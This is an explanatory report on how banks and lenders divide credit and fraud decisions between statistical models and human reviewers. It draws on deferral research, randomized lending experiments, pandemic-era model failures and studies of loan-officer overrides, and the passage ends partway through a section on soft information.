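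To train a system that divides cases between a model and human reviewers, a bank needs past cases that record the facts, the true outcome and what a human decided. Many methods require a decision from every member of the team on every case, which a bank would have to collect specially. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a method that needs only one analyst's decision per case, as ordinary work would produce. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates the probability that a particular analyst would judge the case correctly. The system then gives each case to the model or to an analyst, whichever is most likely to be right. Expensive mistakes count for more in training, so the system minimises the cost of errors instead of their number.

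The researchers tested this on a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, generated from real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. The cost of errors was 8.4% lower on average than with the alternatives, but the nine fraud analysts were simulated. In *FiFAR*, Alves (2023) noted that no public dataset for this kind of research covered financial fraud, and created 50 synthetic analysts to fill the gap. The result therefore shows that the method can exploit patterns in analysts' mistakes, but the simulated analysts were designed to have such patterns, and real analysts may be less predictable.

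Real data also lack the outcomes of refused loans, so a bank cannot easily check whether its reviewers were right to refuse them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out the same gap for declined purchases. A bank could get some of the missing loan outcomes by approving a random sample of the applicants its underwriters wanted to refuse, but it would have to pay for the defaults.

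More complex referral rules don't always work better. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, compared referral rules on predictions of when the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a review at 1, a false alarm at 3 and a missed warm day at 100. Their model, which combined six signals of possible error, was slightly better than plain confidence at identifying the cases the predictor would get wrong. But Chow's confidence rule cost 0.416 a day against 0.567 for their model, and two adapted learning-to-defer methods cost more than 1. Because a missed warm day had such a high cost, a rule had to distinguish a 0.5% risk of error from a 2% risk, and there were too few past errors to learn the difference. A bank with few defaults would have the same difficulty.

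Yu and colleagues also point out that referring a group of cases to a reviewer makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. In their example, the model was right about 93% of the time on the cases it referred, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have lowered accuracy. When some errors cost more than others, as in lending, a bank has to compare the cost of the reviewer's errors with the cost of the model's, instead of comparing their accuracy.

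### More referrals than reviewers

Strict limits on the model's errors can create far more referrals than a bank could handle. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, used records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted the following month. Their method leaves doubtful cases undecided. Among the cases it decides, it keeps both the share of good customers classed as defaulters and the share of defaulters classed as good under a chosen ceiling. The method left 13.5% of customers undecided with a ceiling of 30%, 36.8% at 25%, 58.7% at 20%, and 87.6% at 15%. With a 10% ceiling, it decided almost no cases.

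A bank with these data could not guarantee low rates of both types of error while automating most of its decisions. Better data might change that, since the model had only 23 facts about each customer. Nobody reviewed the undecided cases, so the experiment measures how much review a ceiling on error rates would require, but not whether people would have decided those cases well.

A bank with unlimited review capacity refers every case where review is expected to save more than it costs. Yu and colleagues show that when capacity is limited, the bank should rank the cases by expected saving and refer them in that order until the reviewers' time runs out. In the loan example, the saving is £207 at the cut-off and falls to zero at 5.1% and 17.4%, so the bank should narrow the range from both ends. If the underwriters had time only for reviews that save at least £100, the bank would refer applicants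 between about 8.3% and 14.7%. Each extra reviewer saves less than the one before, because the bank has already referred the cases with the largest savings.

A team of reviewers complicates this. If one analyst is better than everyone else on every case, a system that picks the best decision-maker for each case will send that analyst everything. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* suggests saving the best analyst for the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to be wrong. To do this, Alves and colleagues fix how many cases each person can take in a batch, then search for the allocation with the highest expected number of correct decisions. An analyst may therefore get a case that a busier colleague would have judged better.

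Referring a case to a reviewer also affects the cases waiting behind it. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a study of content moderation, weighs the risk of leaving a post to the AI against the congestion another referral would add to the queue. Under such a rule, the same case might go to a person on a quiet morning and to the model on a busy afternoon. Reviewers also tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which uses image data, models human accuracy as changing with workload and returns hard cases to the AI once fatigue is severe. In lending, either policy would make an applicant's chance of human review depend on the time of day, which a bank might struggle to justify to someone it refused.

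### Why banks block payments first and review them later

Fraud checks put the most pressure on reviewers because fraud is rare and payments are numerous. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments. It therefore produces 5,795 alerts, of which 800 (13.8%) are correct and 4,995 are false. Most alerts are false despite the low error rate because there are 999 legitimate payments for every fraud.

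At five minutes each, the alerts take about 483 hours to review. If the million payments are one day's traffic, the bank needs 69 people who each review for seven hours a day. A stricter threshold that flagged only 0.1% of legitimate payments and caught 60% of frauds would reduce the work to 1,599 alerts and 133 hours, but the bank would miss 400 frauds instead of 200.

Even 69 people could not review card payments while customers wait at the till, so the bank must either allow a flagged payment or block it before anyone reviews it. A block is much easier to undo than a theft. Suppose the average fraud in the example is £100. Blocking all the flagged payments saves £80,000 and inconveniences 4,995 customers, which is worthwhile if each wrongful block does less than about £16 of harm. Reviewing the blocked payments afterwards keeps that harm small.

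Banks have a little more time in Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, where they may hold a suspicious transfer for review for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If nobody has reviewed the transfer by then, it goes through. Once sent, a transfer settles within seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse it. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in the fraud claims it accepted. In one documented case, the first accounts to receive the stolen money passed it on within two to four minutes. Slow review can therefore leave fraud victims without their money, while blocking unreviewed transfers would instead stop some legitimate customers' payments.

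Zeimarani and colleagues simulated Pix to compare ways of using a small team of analysts. With no intervention, victims lost 78.5% of the money at stake. A rule that blocked the highest-scoring transfers and sent the next tier to six analysts cut the loss to 12.1%. With three analysts, 77% of the alerts expired before review, and the loss rose to 32%. Under another rule, which raised fewer alerts as the queue grew, the loss was higher with six analysts (22.1%) but about the same with three (31.4%). When the researchers spread the same analyst hours evenly over the day instead of matching them to the flow of payments, the share of alerts that expired under the first rule rose from 2% to 52%. They warn that the low losses are optimistic, and they had to assume review times and analyst accuracy.

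In the same simulation, the first rule led to 404 refusals of legitimate transfers over 20 days, 361 of them by analysts. The analysts' figure follows from an assumption that they wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate transfers they see, but human review does produce wrongful blocks as well as correct them.

A permanent block needs much stronger evidence than a temporary one. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a method in which analysts check a random sample of cases, and the bank automates an action only if the sample shows, with high confidence, that errors are below a limit. Deng simulated these checks on three public datasets, and the method automated 84% of cases for online purchases, 67% for European card payments and 81% for blockchain transactions. Almost all of these were automatic approvals. Automatic blocking, which required that no more than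 5% of the blocked payments be legitimate, passed only in the blockchain data. In the example above, 86% of the flagged payments are legitimate, so a permanent block would fail this test.

The checks take analysts' time away from ordinary reviews. In the online-purchase data, people handled 27% of all cases at a 5% checking rate, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Their share fell to 23% at a 10% rate but rose to 38% at a 30% rate, because the checks used up the time that automation saved.

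### What a wrongly frozen account costs

A bank that reviews alerts after the block still needs enough reviewers, because a backlog then delays customers instead of payments. Suppose the bank in the example employs 60 reviewers instead of 69 and can handle 420 hours of alerts a day when 483 arrive. The backlog grows by 63 hours a day, and after a month a new alert waits four and a half days.

If a bank wrongly blocks a single card payment, the customer might confirm it by text message and try again. A frozen account is far worse because it cuts the customer off from all the money in it. Suppose someone has £1,400 in an account, with £900 of rent due tomorrow, and the bank freezes it because of a false alert about one payment. The rent and a credit-card bill go unpaid. The missed bill goes on the customer's credit file, where it can lower their score and help cause a false rejection when they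 next apply for a loan elsewhere.

Estimates of this harm are hard to find. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that a wrongly refused transfer costs a customer 50 reais plus 2% of the amount, or about 58 reais on an average transfer of 414. That may be reasonable for one refused transfer, but it doesn't account for how the harm from a frozen account grows over time.

The cut-off formula applies here too. An average alert has a 13.8% chance of being real, so if a thief could take the whole £1,400, freezing the account is worthwhile only if a wrongful freeze does less than about £224 of harm. At £60 a day, the harm to the customer reaches that limit in under four days. With a four-and-a-half-day review backlog, a freeze that was justified on the first day will have done more expected harm than good before a reviewer opens the case.

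A bank that considers only its own costs will freeze too many accounts and hire too few people to release them. If analysts review the accounts with the highest risk scores first, the customers most likely to be innocent wait the longest.

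## Automated lending compared with human lending

Whether a bank should refer a case to an underwriter depends on how well its underwriters judge applicants compared with the model. The bank might run the model on old applications and compare its choices with the underwriters', but it sees repayment only on the loans it made. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because past human decisions select which outcomes, or "labels", enter the data. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them.

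### What old loan records cannot show

Suppose 1,000 people with identical files apply for the £8,000 loan. An underwriter phones each of them, approves 600 and refuses 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 30 (5%) default. A model trained on these records will give everyone with this file a 5% probability of default. That is below the 11.8% cut-off, so the model would approve all 1,000.

If the underwriter learned nothing useful from the phone calls, the refused applicants would also have defaulted at a rate of 5%, and lending to them would have earned the bank £184,000. If the underwriter learned of real problems from the calls, and 20% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, lending to them would have lost the bank £224,000. The bank's records are the same in both cases, so the bank can't use them to tell whether the model is better than the underwriter.

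Statistical methods can narrow the gap in repayment data on refused applicants only by adding assumptions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating refusals as correct where experts consistently refuse a type of case. This helps to train a model, but it assumes that the experts are right about the cases in dispute. When the decision-maker knows things the records leave out, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only partial answers. A precise answer requires that, among applicants with the same file, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. Underwriters' phone calls are meant to gather information about repayment that the file lacks, and approvals based on that information would break this condition.

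Random assignment avoids the problem. Suppose the bank tosses a coin to send half of the 1,000 applicants to the model and half to the underwriter, and acts on every decision. If the phone calls are useful, the underwriter's half should earn about £138,000 and the model's half about £26,000. If they are useless, the model's half should earn about £230,000. The bank still never learns what would have happened to the people it refused, but it doesn't need to, because a refusal earns nothing in either half.

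### A randomised experiment at a US car lender

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a lender's randomized experiment on car loans to subprime borrowers, meaning people with poor credit records. In this market, a dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to a human underwriter or to an automated system that approved and priced loans by itself. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans.

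The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit in relative terms, as profit rose by 2.7 percentage points from 26.4% of the money invested. Their default rate was 1.6 points lower, a relative drop of 6.8%. Many of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate their final profit. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, the results were similar, with profit 2.5 points higher and the default rate 1.7 points lower.

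Part of the extra profit came from borrowers, who paid interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on the machine's loans, or about $80 in the first year of an $18,000 loan. Najafzadeh Khoei (2026), in *Essays in Consumer Credit Markets*, estimates that an extra percentage point of interest raises the default rate on car loans by 0.41 points. By that estimate, the machine's higher rates should have raised defaults by about 0.2 points, yet defaults fell by 1.6 points. The machine must therefore also have been better at matching the price to the risk or at choosing borrowers.

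The system was also more consistent than people, whose rates strayed slightly further from what the loans' recorded features would predict. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found in *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the study, that dealers received their money a little sooner on the machine's loans. The wait for payment includes checking the borrower's documents, so automating the lending decision could shorten only part of it.

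*Rise of the Machines* has no data on the characteristics of rejected applicants. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of the paper, pointed out that this makes it hard to check that the lender assigned applications at random. The missing data also means that the experiment compares profit per loan, so a machine that rejected many good borrowers could still look better. But the machine made close to half of the loans, which suggests that its higher profit per loan didn't come from lending much less.

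### The gap on difficult loans

The machine's lead in profit was largest where one might expect human judgement to help most. The table gives this lead in percentage points, using figures from the online appendix to the study by Jansen and colleagues.

| Debt relative to income | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Medium | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
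| Low | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

Jansen and colleagues also measured each loan's complexity, meaning how far off a forecast of default was likely to be for that kind of loan. The machine's lead over human lenders grew with complexity. Once they took complexity into account, they found no significant evidence that the lead also grew with the likelihood of default. People therefore seem to have struggled more with loans that were hard to predict than with loans that were simply risky.

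One cause, according to the study, was a conflict of interest. Underwriters earned an average of $41 for each contract, as well as quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. The payment per contract gave them a reason to win auctions even when the loan was priced too low for its risk. For high-risk borrowers, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate on loans above 125% of the car's value. For a car worth $14,000, the limit was $17,500, so an underwriter could offer a much more competitive rate on a loan of $17,400 than on one of $17,600.

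The underwriters followed the lender's rule but defeated its purpose. The loans they approved clustered just below the limit, and the borrowers were more likely to have been bankrupt. On loans just below the limit, the machine's advantage over the underwriters was 8 points greater in defaults over three years, and 5 points greater in profit, than on other loans near the limit.

The other cause was that underwriters had difficulty combining many facts. To make the job manageable, the lender gave them guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers, and everyone in a tier got the same rate. The machine put the same kinds of facts into an equation from a regression, a standard statistical method, so it could respond to small differences between borrowers. Some of the underwriters' disadvantage may have come from the crude tiers the lender had designed.

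Indarte noted that complex loans might also be easier to manipulate, so the larger gap on those loans could reflect incentives as well as limited attention. She suggested testing whether underwriters clustered below the 125% limit more often when a loan was complex.

### Should people get the difficult cases?

In the car loan experiment, automating the difficult loans would have raised the lender's profits most. This suggests that the common advice to banks, to automate easy cases and send difficult ones to people, could be backwards. If a person and a model do about equally well on easy loans, automating those saves staff time but barely changes the quality of decisions.

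However, the experiment did not test referral, in which underwriters review only the difficult applications. Its underwriters were paid on commission and handled a random half of all applications. A salaried underwriter with an hour for each difficult file might do better, and one who also saw the model's estimate might do better still. The next section covers underwriters who see the model's estimate.

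Difficulty alone is a poor reason to refer a case to a person. Some cases are hard because the recorded facts interact in complicated ways, and a model is likely to handle those better than a person. Others are hard because the decisive fact is missing, such as whether a builder's biggest customer has paid a late invoice. A reviewer can settle that with a phone call, so the bank should refer the builder's case and leave the complicated ones to the model.

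### How loan officers used the facts in front of them

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a setting with less room for conflicts of interest. A Chinese lender made unsecured loans averaging about 55,000 yuan ($8,000) to small businesses. It charged all borrowers roughly the same interest rate, so a loan officer's main decision after approval was how much to lend. Officers did not look for customers, and the lender's system assigned applicants to them at random.

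Liu had more than 30,000 contracts from 2011 to 2015 and all the recorded information the officers had seen. He trained a machine-learning model on some of the loans to predict repayment and tested it on the rest. For each month, he reassigned the loan sizes the officers had approved, giving the largest to the borrowers the model rated safest, but never more than a borrower had requested. The lender would therefore have needed no extra money.

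Nobody received these reassigned loans, so Liu had to estimate how borrowers would have repaid them. Applicants were assigned to officers at random, so generous and strict officers had similar applicants, and he could use the difference in their loan sizes to estimate how size affects repayment. He estimated that the model would have earned a profit of 21.5% of the money lent, compared with 15.6% for the officers. The comparison covers only applicants the lender had approved, so it does not show whether the model would have been better at deciding whom to refuse.

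A simple linear model, which adds up the effect of each fact separately, would have earned 13.5%, less than the officers did. The model that beat the officers used decision trees, which can account for combinations of facts. For example, an owner's education may matter more in one industry than in another. When Liu trained this model only on data from earlier months, it began to beat the officers in the sixth month.

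Of the 205 recorded variables, 147 were useful to the model, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. Officers also gave too much weight to facts that stood out, such as a sharp fall in cash flow. Liu counted a borrower as having salient information if at least one accounting figure was among the worst 5%. This was true of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who repaid, so it was a modest warning sign. If 10% of all borrowers default, a borrower with this sign has about a 16.5% chance of defaulting. Officers overreacted to it and lent these borrowers too little.

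More experienced officers were no less biased than others, and may have been more biased. A typical officer had handled thousands of applications, but officers may still learn little from that much practice when results take a year or more to arrive and there are no results for refused applicants.

Officers were better at finding new information. Liu trained another model to imitate how each officer used the recorded facts, and treated the remaining differences between the model's loan sizes and the officer's as a sign of soft information from phone calls and photographs. These differences helped predict who would repay, especially among borrowers with figures that stood out. Officers overreacted to alarming figures, but also asked useful questions because of them.

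### When conditions change

These comparisons describe fairly ordinary years. The strongest argument against full automation is that even if a model is better on average, a bank should worry about the years when the model fails. A model is trained on past data, so its predictions can be wrong for most of a bank's borrowers at once when conditions change. By then, a fully automated bank may have no underwriters left to take over.

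During the pandemic in 2020, government support and payment holidays kept missed payments off many people's credit files, which raised their scores. A borrower whose score would normally have been 660 might have had 700, and a model would have treated them like borrowers who scored 700 in earlier years. An underwriter who knew that the borrower worked in a restaurant could have ignored the improvement.

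Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, used US disclosures that record whether a person or a system underwrote each car loan. She compared fully automated lenders, such as Ford Credit, with lenders that used both methods, such as Toyota's finance arm. After the pandemic began, the share of loans that defaulted within three years rose by 2.6 percentage points more at the fully automated lenders, a large difference given the sample average of 4.7%. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value.

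Fully automated lenders also raised their interest rates by about 0.4 points relative to the others. Najafzadeh Khoei estimates that this would add less than 0.2 points to the default rate, so it explains little of the gap. However, automation was not randomly assigned, so the lenders may have differed in other ways.

Khoei therefore also looked at loans within two lenders, Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance arms, where automation became more common above certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below these scores should be similar. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. Afterwards, Khoei estimates that automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, which is hard to take literally because only 2.7% of all the loans in that sample defaulted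 within three years. Crossing one of the thresholds made automation only about 8 percentage points more likely, so the method multiplies a small difference in default rates, and any error in it, more than tenfold.

After the pandemic began, the automated loans were larger and longer than loans that people had approved. Khoei infers that underwriters had tightened their terms while the models stayed the same. The performance gap later narrowed and reversed, which she attributes to lenders updating their models with new data.

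Whether such a failure outweighs the ordinary benefits of automation depends on the borrowers. If a lender recovers half of what defaulters owe, 2.6 extra defaults per 100 loans would cost it about 1.3% of the money lent during the shock. Automation earned the subprime lender an extra 2.7% in ordinary years, so one bad year in ten would not cancel its gains unless the shock hit its riskier borrowers many times harder. A lender with safer customers might gain much less from automation in ordinary years, and one bad year could cost it more than it had gained.

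The pandemic evidence also does not show what kind of human judgement a bank needs. Managers could lend less, and for shorter periods, by changing the system's limits for every application, without anyone reviewing individual files. Canals-Cerda (2026), in *Model Risk Under CECL*, draws on more than 20 years of car-loan data and recommends models that banks can adapt quickly to shocks. The paper is about forecasting losses on existing loans, but the same approach could help with approvals. Underwriters would still have an advantage where borrowers with the same score face different risks, as a nurse and a waiter did in 2020.

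### One error, thousands of cases

A mistake can do more damage when an automated system makes it than when one employee does. Suppose a bank gets 100,000 applications a year, and its software wrongly reads a blank income field as zero on 3% of them and refuses those 3,000 people. If one of 40 underwriters made the same mistake, that person would refuse about 75, and a colleague might notice that similar applicants were getting different answers. The risk is larger still when many banks share one model.

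Wells Fargo disclosed in 2018 that a calculation error in its software had led it to deny mortgage modifications, which reduce payments for borrowers in difficulty, to more than 800 customers who qualified. The bank later foreclosed on more than 500 of them. The error had lasted for years. Wrongful refusals are easy to miss because a lender can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid, which is known as the selective-labels problem.

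Once a bank finds an error in its software, though, it can correct it everywhere and rerun old cases to find everyone affected. That would be hard with 40 underwriters who had each made different mistakes. People can also repeat an error across a whole bank if they share the same incentives, as the car lender's underwriters did at the 125% limit.

### Known rules and people who exploit them

People can exploit a fixed rule. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Keys and others, who found a surge in US mortgages just above a credit score of 620, the level at which lenders could sell them on more easily. Loans just above the threshold defaulted more often than those just below it, even though a higher score should mean less risk. Here, as at the car lender, the people exploiting the rule worked in lending.

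Borrowers have also manipulated automated credit scores. In the 2000s, US companies charged people with poor credit to become authorised users of a stranger's credit card, which added the stranger's good record to the borrower's credit file. Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, changed its formula in response. An underwriter might have questioned why a 22-year-old had a 25-year-old account, but a scorecard with no rule for this would have raised the applicant's score.

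Removing the underwriter therefore stops gaming by underwriters but not by outsiders. The car lender's automated system earned no commission and showed no similar bias toward loans just below the limit. But outsiders can more easily learn a fixed rule by trial and error, so an automated lender still needs staff to look for suspicious patterns across applications, even if they don't decide any applications themselves.

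### Keeping staff who can take over

When the pandemic began, the fully automated lenders in Khoei's study had no underwriters to move loans to. The mixed lenders' automated share fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which Khoei attributes to overworked staff and the time it takes to train new ones. Keeping some underwriters therefore offers only limited protection, since a team that normally handles a tenth of applications cannot suddenly handle them all.

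A lender with no fallback for when its models fail may stop lending. Khoei reports that a study by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz found that online small-business lenders sharply reduced credit in March 2020 because their models had become unreliable. This protected the lenders from bad loans, but businesses lost access to credit when many needed it most.

A bank can rebuild its human review if it has time. *The value of Man in AI and Man* describes a Chinese small-business lender, not the one Liu studied, that relied on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023 and then brought loan officers back, partly to reach customers for whom soft information might matter more. Rebuilding during a crisis would be much harder. Underwriters who stay but see few cases could plausibly lose their skill too, but Khoei's data can't separate lost skill from a shortage of staff.

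### How people perform under the same pressure

Supporters of automation can reply that people are unreliable in a crisis too. D'Acunto, Gao and colleagues, in *Subjective Expectations and Financial Intermediation*, found that loan officers' views on inflation, growth and interest rates varied widely and affected their lending. Officers made different decisions about the same borrower at the same time. Officers who were more optimistic about the economy were also more lenient towards borrowers whose finances were getting worse. In a downturn, an applicant's chances could therefore depend on which officer reviewed the application.

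*Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found that relying on soft information led to worse loans at a large US credit union when officers were busy. A recession would also give many more borrowers the kind of alarming figures that Liu's officers overreacted to, so officers might refuse or reduce loans that would have been repaid.

Khoei's results suggest that, despite these weaknesses, underwriters as a group performed better than the models in 2020. But the mixed lenders asked them to take on only a little extra work. A bank that expects its underwriters to replace the model in an emergency needs enough of them to avoid overloading them, and must pay for that spare capacity in ordinary years.

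## When loan officers improve on the model

At the US car lender, underwriters and the automated system never worked on the same applications. When a loan officer sees the model's recommendation before deciding, the value of the review depends on how much the officer's changes improve on that recommendation.

### What happens in an override

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang processes loan applications. An employee called a customer officer helps the applicant fill in the form. The lender's AI combines the form with more than 20,000 variables, drawn from sources such as the central bank's credit registry, purchased data and records of the applicant's spending. It then produces a report that recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, proposes an amount, an interest rate and a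 term.

A loan officer reads the report and meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour. The loan officer makes the final decision, can change any part of the recommendation, and files a written justification. One loan officer noted that an applicant had a lawsuit pending but was the plaintiff. Another wrote that a food producer's son was willing to share the interest payments. The lender can also use these notes to find out what its model lacks. If loan officers keep recording that applicants were plaintiffs, the lender could add each applicant's role in a lawsuit to the model's data, and officers would no longer need to correct for it.

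Some lenders give their staff less freedom. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied suppliers that sell goods on credit. Some required staff to follow the model's recommendation, some allowed limited departures, and others allowed departures only with a senior manager's approval.

### Measuring overrides

Suppose a model would approve 3,000 of 10,000 applicants and refuse the other 7,000, and officers then make the final decisions.

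| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model would approve 3,000 | 2,700; the bank sees who repays | 300 high-side overrides; no outcome |
| Model would refuse 7,000 | 4,200 low-side overrides; the bank sees who repays | 2,800; no outcome |

The high-side override rate is 300 out of 3,000, or 10%, and the low-side rate is 4,200 out of 7,000, or 60%. Of the 6,900 loans the bank makes, 61% go to people the model would have refused. That share is easy to confuse with the low-side rate. If the model had refused 42,000 applicants instead of 7,000, the same 4,200 approvals would still make up 61% of the bank's loans, but the low-side rate would be 10%.

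The bank can check its low-side overrides against later defaults. Suppose 9% of the borrowers approved by override default on the £8,000 loan, where the cut-off was 11.8%. Each of these loans then earns the bank £188 on average, so the overrides are worthwhile even if only 4% of the bank's other borrowers default. Comparing the overrides' default rate with the bank's average would make the officers seem careless when their decisions were good.

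One officer's record is harder to judge. If an officer makes 100 low-side overrides, each with a true default risk of 8%, there is a 10% chance that 12 or more of the borrowers will default, in which case the officer will appear to have lost the bank money.

When an officer refuses an applicant the model would approve (a high-side override), the bank cannot learn whether that applicant would have repaid, which is the selective-labels problem. An officer judged only on defaults therefore has a reason to refuse any doubtful applicant, since only bad approvals go on the officer's record. Costello and colleagues could not observe refusals for their study, so in one test they counted a customer's disappearance from a supplier's records as a refusal, though some of these customers may have ordered nothing that month.

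These rates also don't count changes to loan terms. An officer who doubles the size of a loan that the model would approve has departed from the model's advice, but the bank's records will show agreement.

### An experiment with a slider

Costello and colleagues studied suppliers that offer trade credit, where a customer receives goods now and pays later. The suppliers subscribe to a platform called Credit2B and send it their payment records every month. A neural network predicts whether each customer will pay on time, and the platform turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line. The experiment covered 428 of these suppliers and close to 500,000 customers.

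On 30 November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider, set at the recommended credit line, that they could move up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. Moving it also changed the credit report that many of them needed for their approval files. The other lenders saw only the recommendation, but could still depart from it if their employers' rules allowed. Before the experiment, the amounts that both groups lent already differed from the recommendation by about half on average. The experiment therefore compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, and did not compare human decisions with fully automated ones.

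The lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommendation by 18% more than the control group did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores, without lending more in total. Even so, late payments fell 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's over the next two months.

This improvement appeared only with very opaque private firms, which had neither public accounts nor a page on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. Lenders without the slider did just as well with listed companies and with private firms on social media. The opaque firms made up only about 11% of the private-borrower records that the researchers used to compare how lenders adjusted credit, so discretion helped with a small part of the portfolio. A social media page may simply be a sign that other information about a firm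 is available for a model to use.

The lenders' notes give some idea of what they knew. Lenders had recorded a comment about the borrower for 18% of the loans where they departed widely from the recommendation, compared with 6% of those where they departed slightly. In one comment, a lender reported a rumour that a customer had lost its biggest client, and in another, a lender wrote that the owner's daughters had really been running the company for years.

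Lenders also adjusted credit more for new customers than for old ones, even though private knowledge might be expected to build up over a long relationship. They told the researchers that they investigate new customers closely, and the model has few past transactions with those customers to learn from.

Discretion worsened credit risk where many suppliers competed for the same customer. More of these customers' payments were late, and their platform scores fell by 1.2 points out of 100 relative to the control group. However, suppliers with the slider had a 68% larger increase in sales orders. That estimate is imprecise, and the order data cover each supplier's whole business, so the extra orders may not have come from the riskier customers.

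A supplier can have good reason to take such a risk. Suppose it sells goods for $10,000 that cost it $7,000. It gains $3,000 if the customer pays and loses $7,000 if not, so by the cut-off formula it should sell whenever the chance of non-payment is below 30%. A model trained only to predict late payment doesn't account for the profit on the goods, but the supplier's staff can. A bank has no such profit to offset bad loans. If its officers relaxed their standards to win customers from rivals, it would take on extra risk for little more than the interest.

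### Why a Chinese lender brought officers back

Officers made the lending decisions at the Zhejiang lender until 2021, when it began relying on AI alone. According to Chen and colleagues, the lender brought officers back in mid-2023 because of a cap on interest rates. The AI had offset high risks by charging high rates. When the cap limited this, the AI rejected so many applicants that the lender struggled to grow.

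For example, suppose a lender pays 5% a year for its funds and loses 60% of the loan when a borrower defaults. To break even on one-year loans to people with a 30% probability of default, it must charge about 33% interest. If interest rates are capped at 24%, it loses money on average lending to anyone whose probability of default is above 22.6%, so the AI should refuse them all.

An officer cannot charge more than the cap either. But suppose interviews reveal that half the people in the 30% group have a 15% risk and the other half a 45% risk. The lender can then break even on the safer half at 16.5% interest. The cap therefore made it more valuable to distinguish between borrowers the AI had given the same risk estimate.

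The lender had to hire officers for the new system, and they were not the ones who had made decisions before 2021.

### Did the officers add value?

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that the lender approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, officers approved 162,000 yuan at 14.5% for 25 months, while the AI had proposed 127,000 yuan at 18.2% for 17 months.

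The researchers compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. In their worked example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the lender made 5,933 yuan in profit. They assumed that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much, and the lender would have made 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution was the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

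This method favours larger loans. The AI's loan would have earned 7.0% of the money lent, compared with 5.9% for the officer's. If the lender could have lent the remaining 50,000 yuan to someone else at the same 7.0% return, it would have earned more by following the AI. But this lender had been rejecting so many applicants that it could not grow, so the money might well have gone unlent.

The average contribution also depends on what would have happened to the loans that the AI wanted to refuse. The researchers changed their assumption about this between the December 2025 and April 2026 drafts. The share of positive contributions in the later column comes from the slides for the revised study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

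| | December 2025 draft | April 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average interest rate assumed under the AI | 18.15% | 16.39% |
| Average profit per loan under the AI | 13,377 yuan | 12,109 yuan |
| Average profit per loan under the officers | 13,153 yuan | 13,153 yuan |
| Officers' mean contribution, as a share of the loan | −0.495% | +0.209% |
| Median contribution | 0.020% | 0.177% |
| Loans with a positive contribution | 52% | 57% |

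The December draft assumed that borrowers the AI would have refused would have paid the high rate it proposed for them. The April draft instead uses the average rate on the previous month's loans, as if the lender had lent the money to other people. This is more realistic, since a lender that followed the AI would not have made the original loans. With this change, the officers' average contribution went from negative to positive, although their profits stayed the same.

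The difference is large for a lender deciding whether to employ officers. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024. At the April draft's average gain of 1,044 yuan a loan, that officer would have gained the lender about 827,000 yuan over the year, before salary. By the December figures, the same officer would have cost the lender about 177,000 yuan on top of salary.

Changes to the loan amount accounted for most of the differences in contribution that the researchers could explain, partly because of how they estimated the AI's profit. After they controlled for the amount, rate and term, whether the AI had recommended refusal made no measurable difference. A lender that tracks only approvals and refusals could therefore miss the changes that affect its profit most.

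### Soft information, personal ties and fatigue

The contribution varied much more from loan to loan than the averages suggest, with a standard deviation of 6.2% of the amount borrowed. The April draft links part of this variation to circumstances the lender recorded. The table gives the difference in contribution between loans with and without each circumstance, in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

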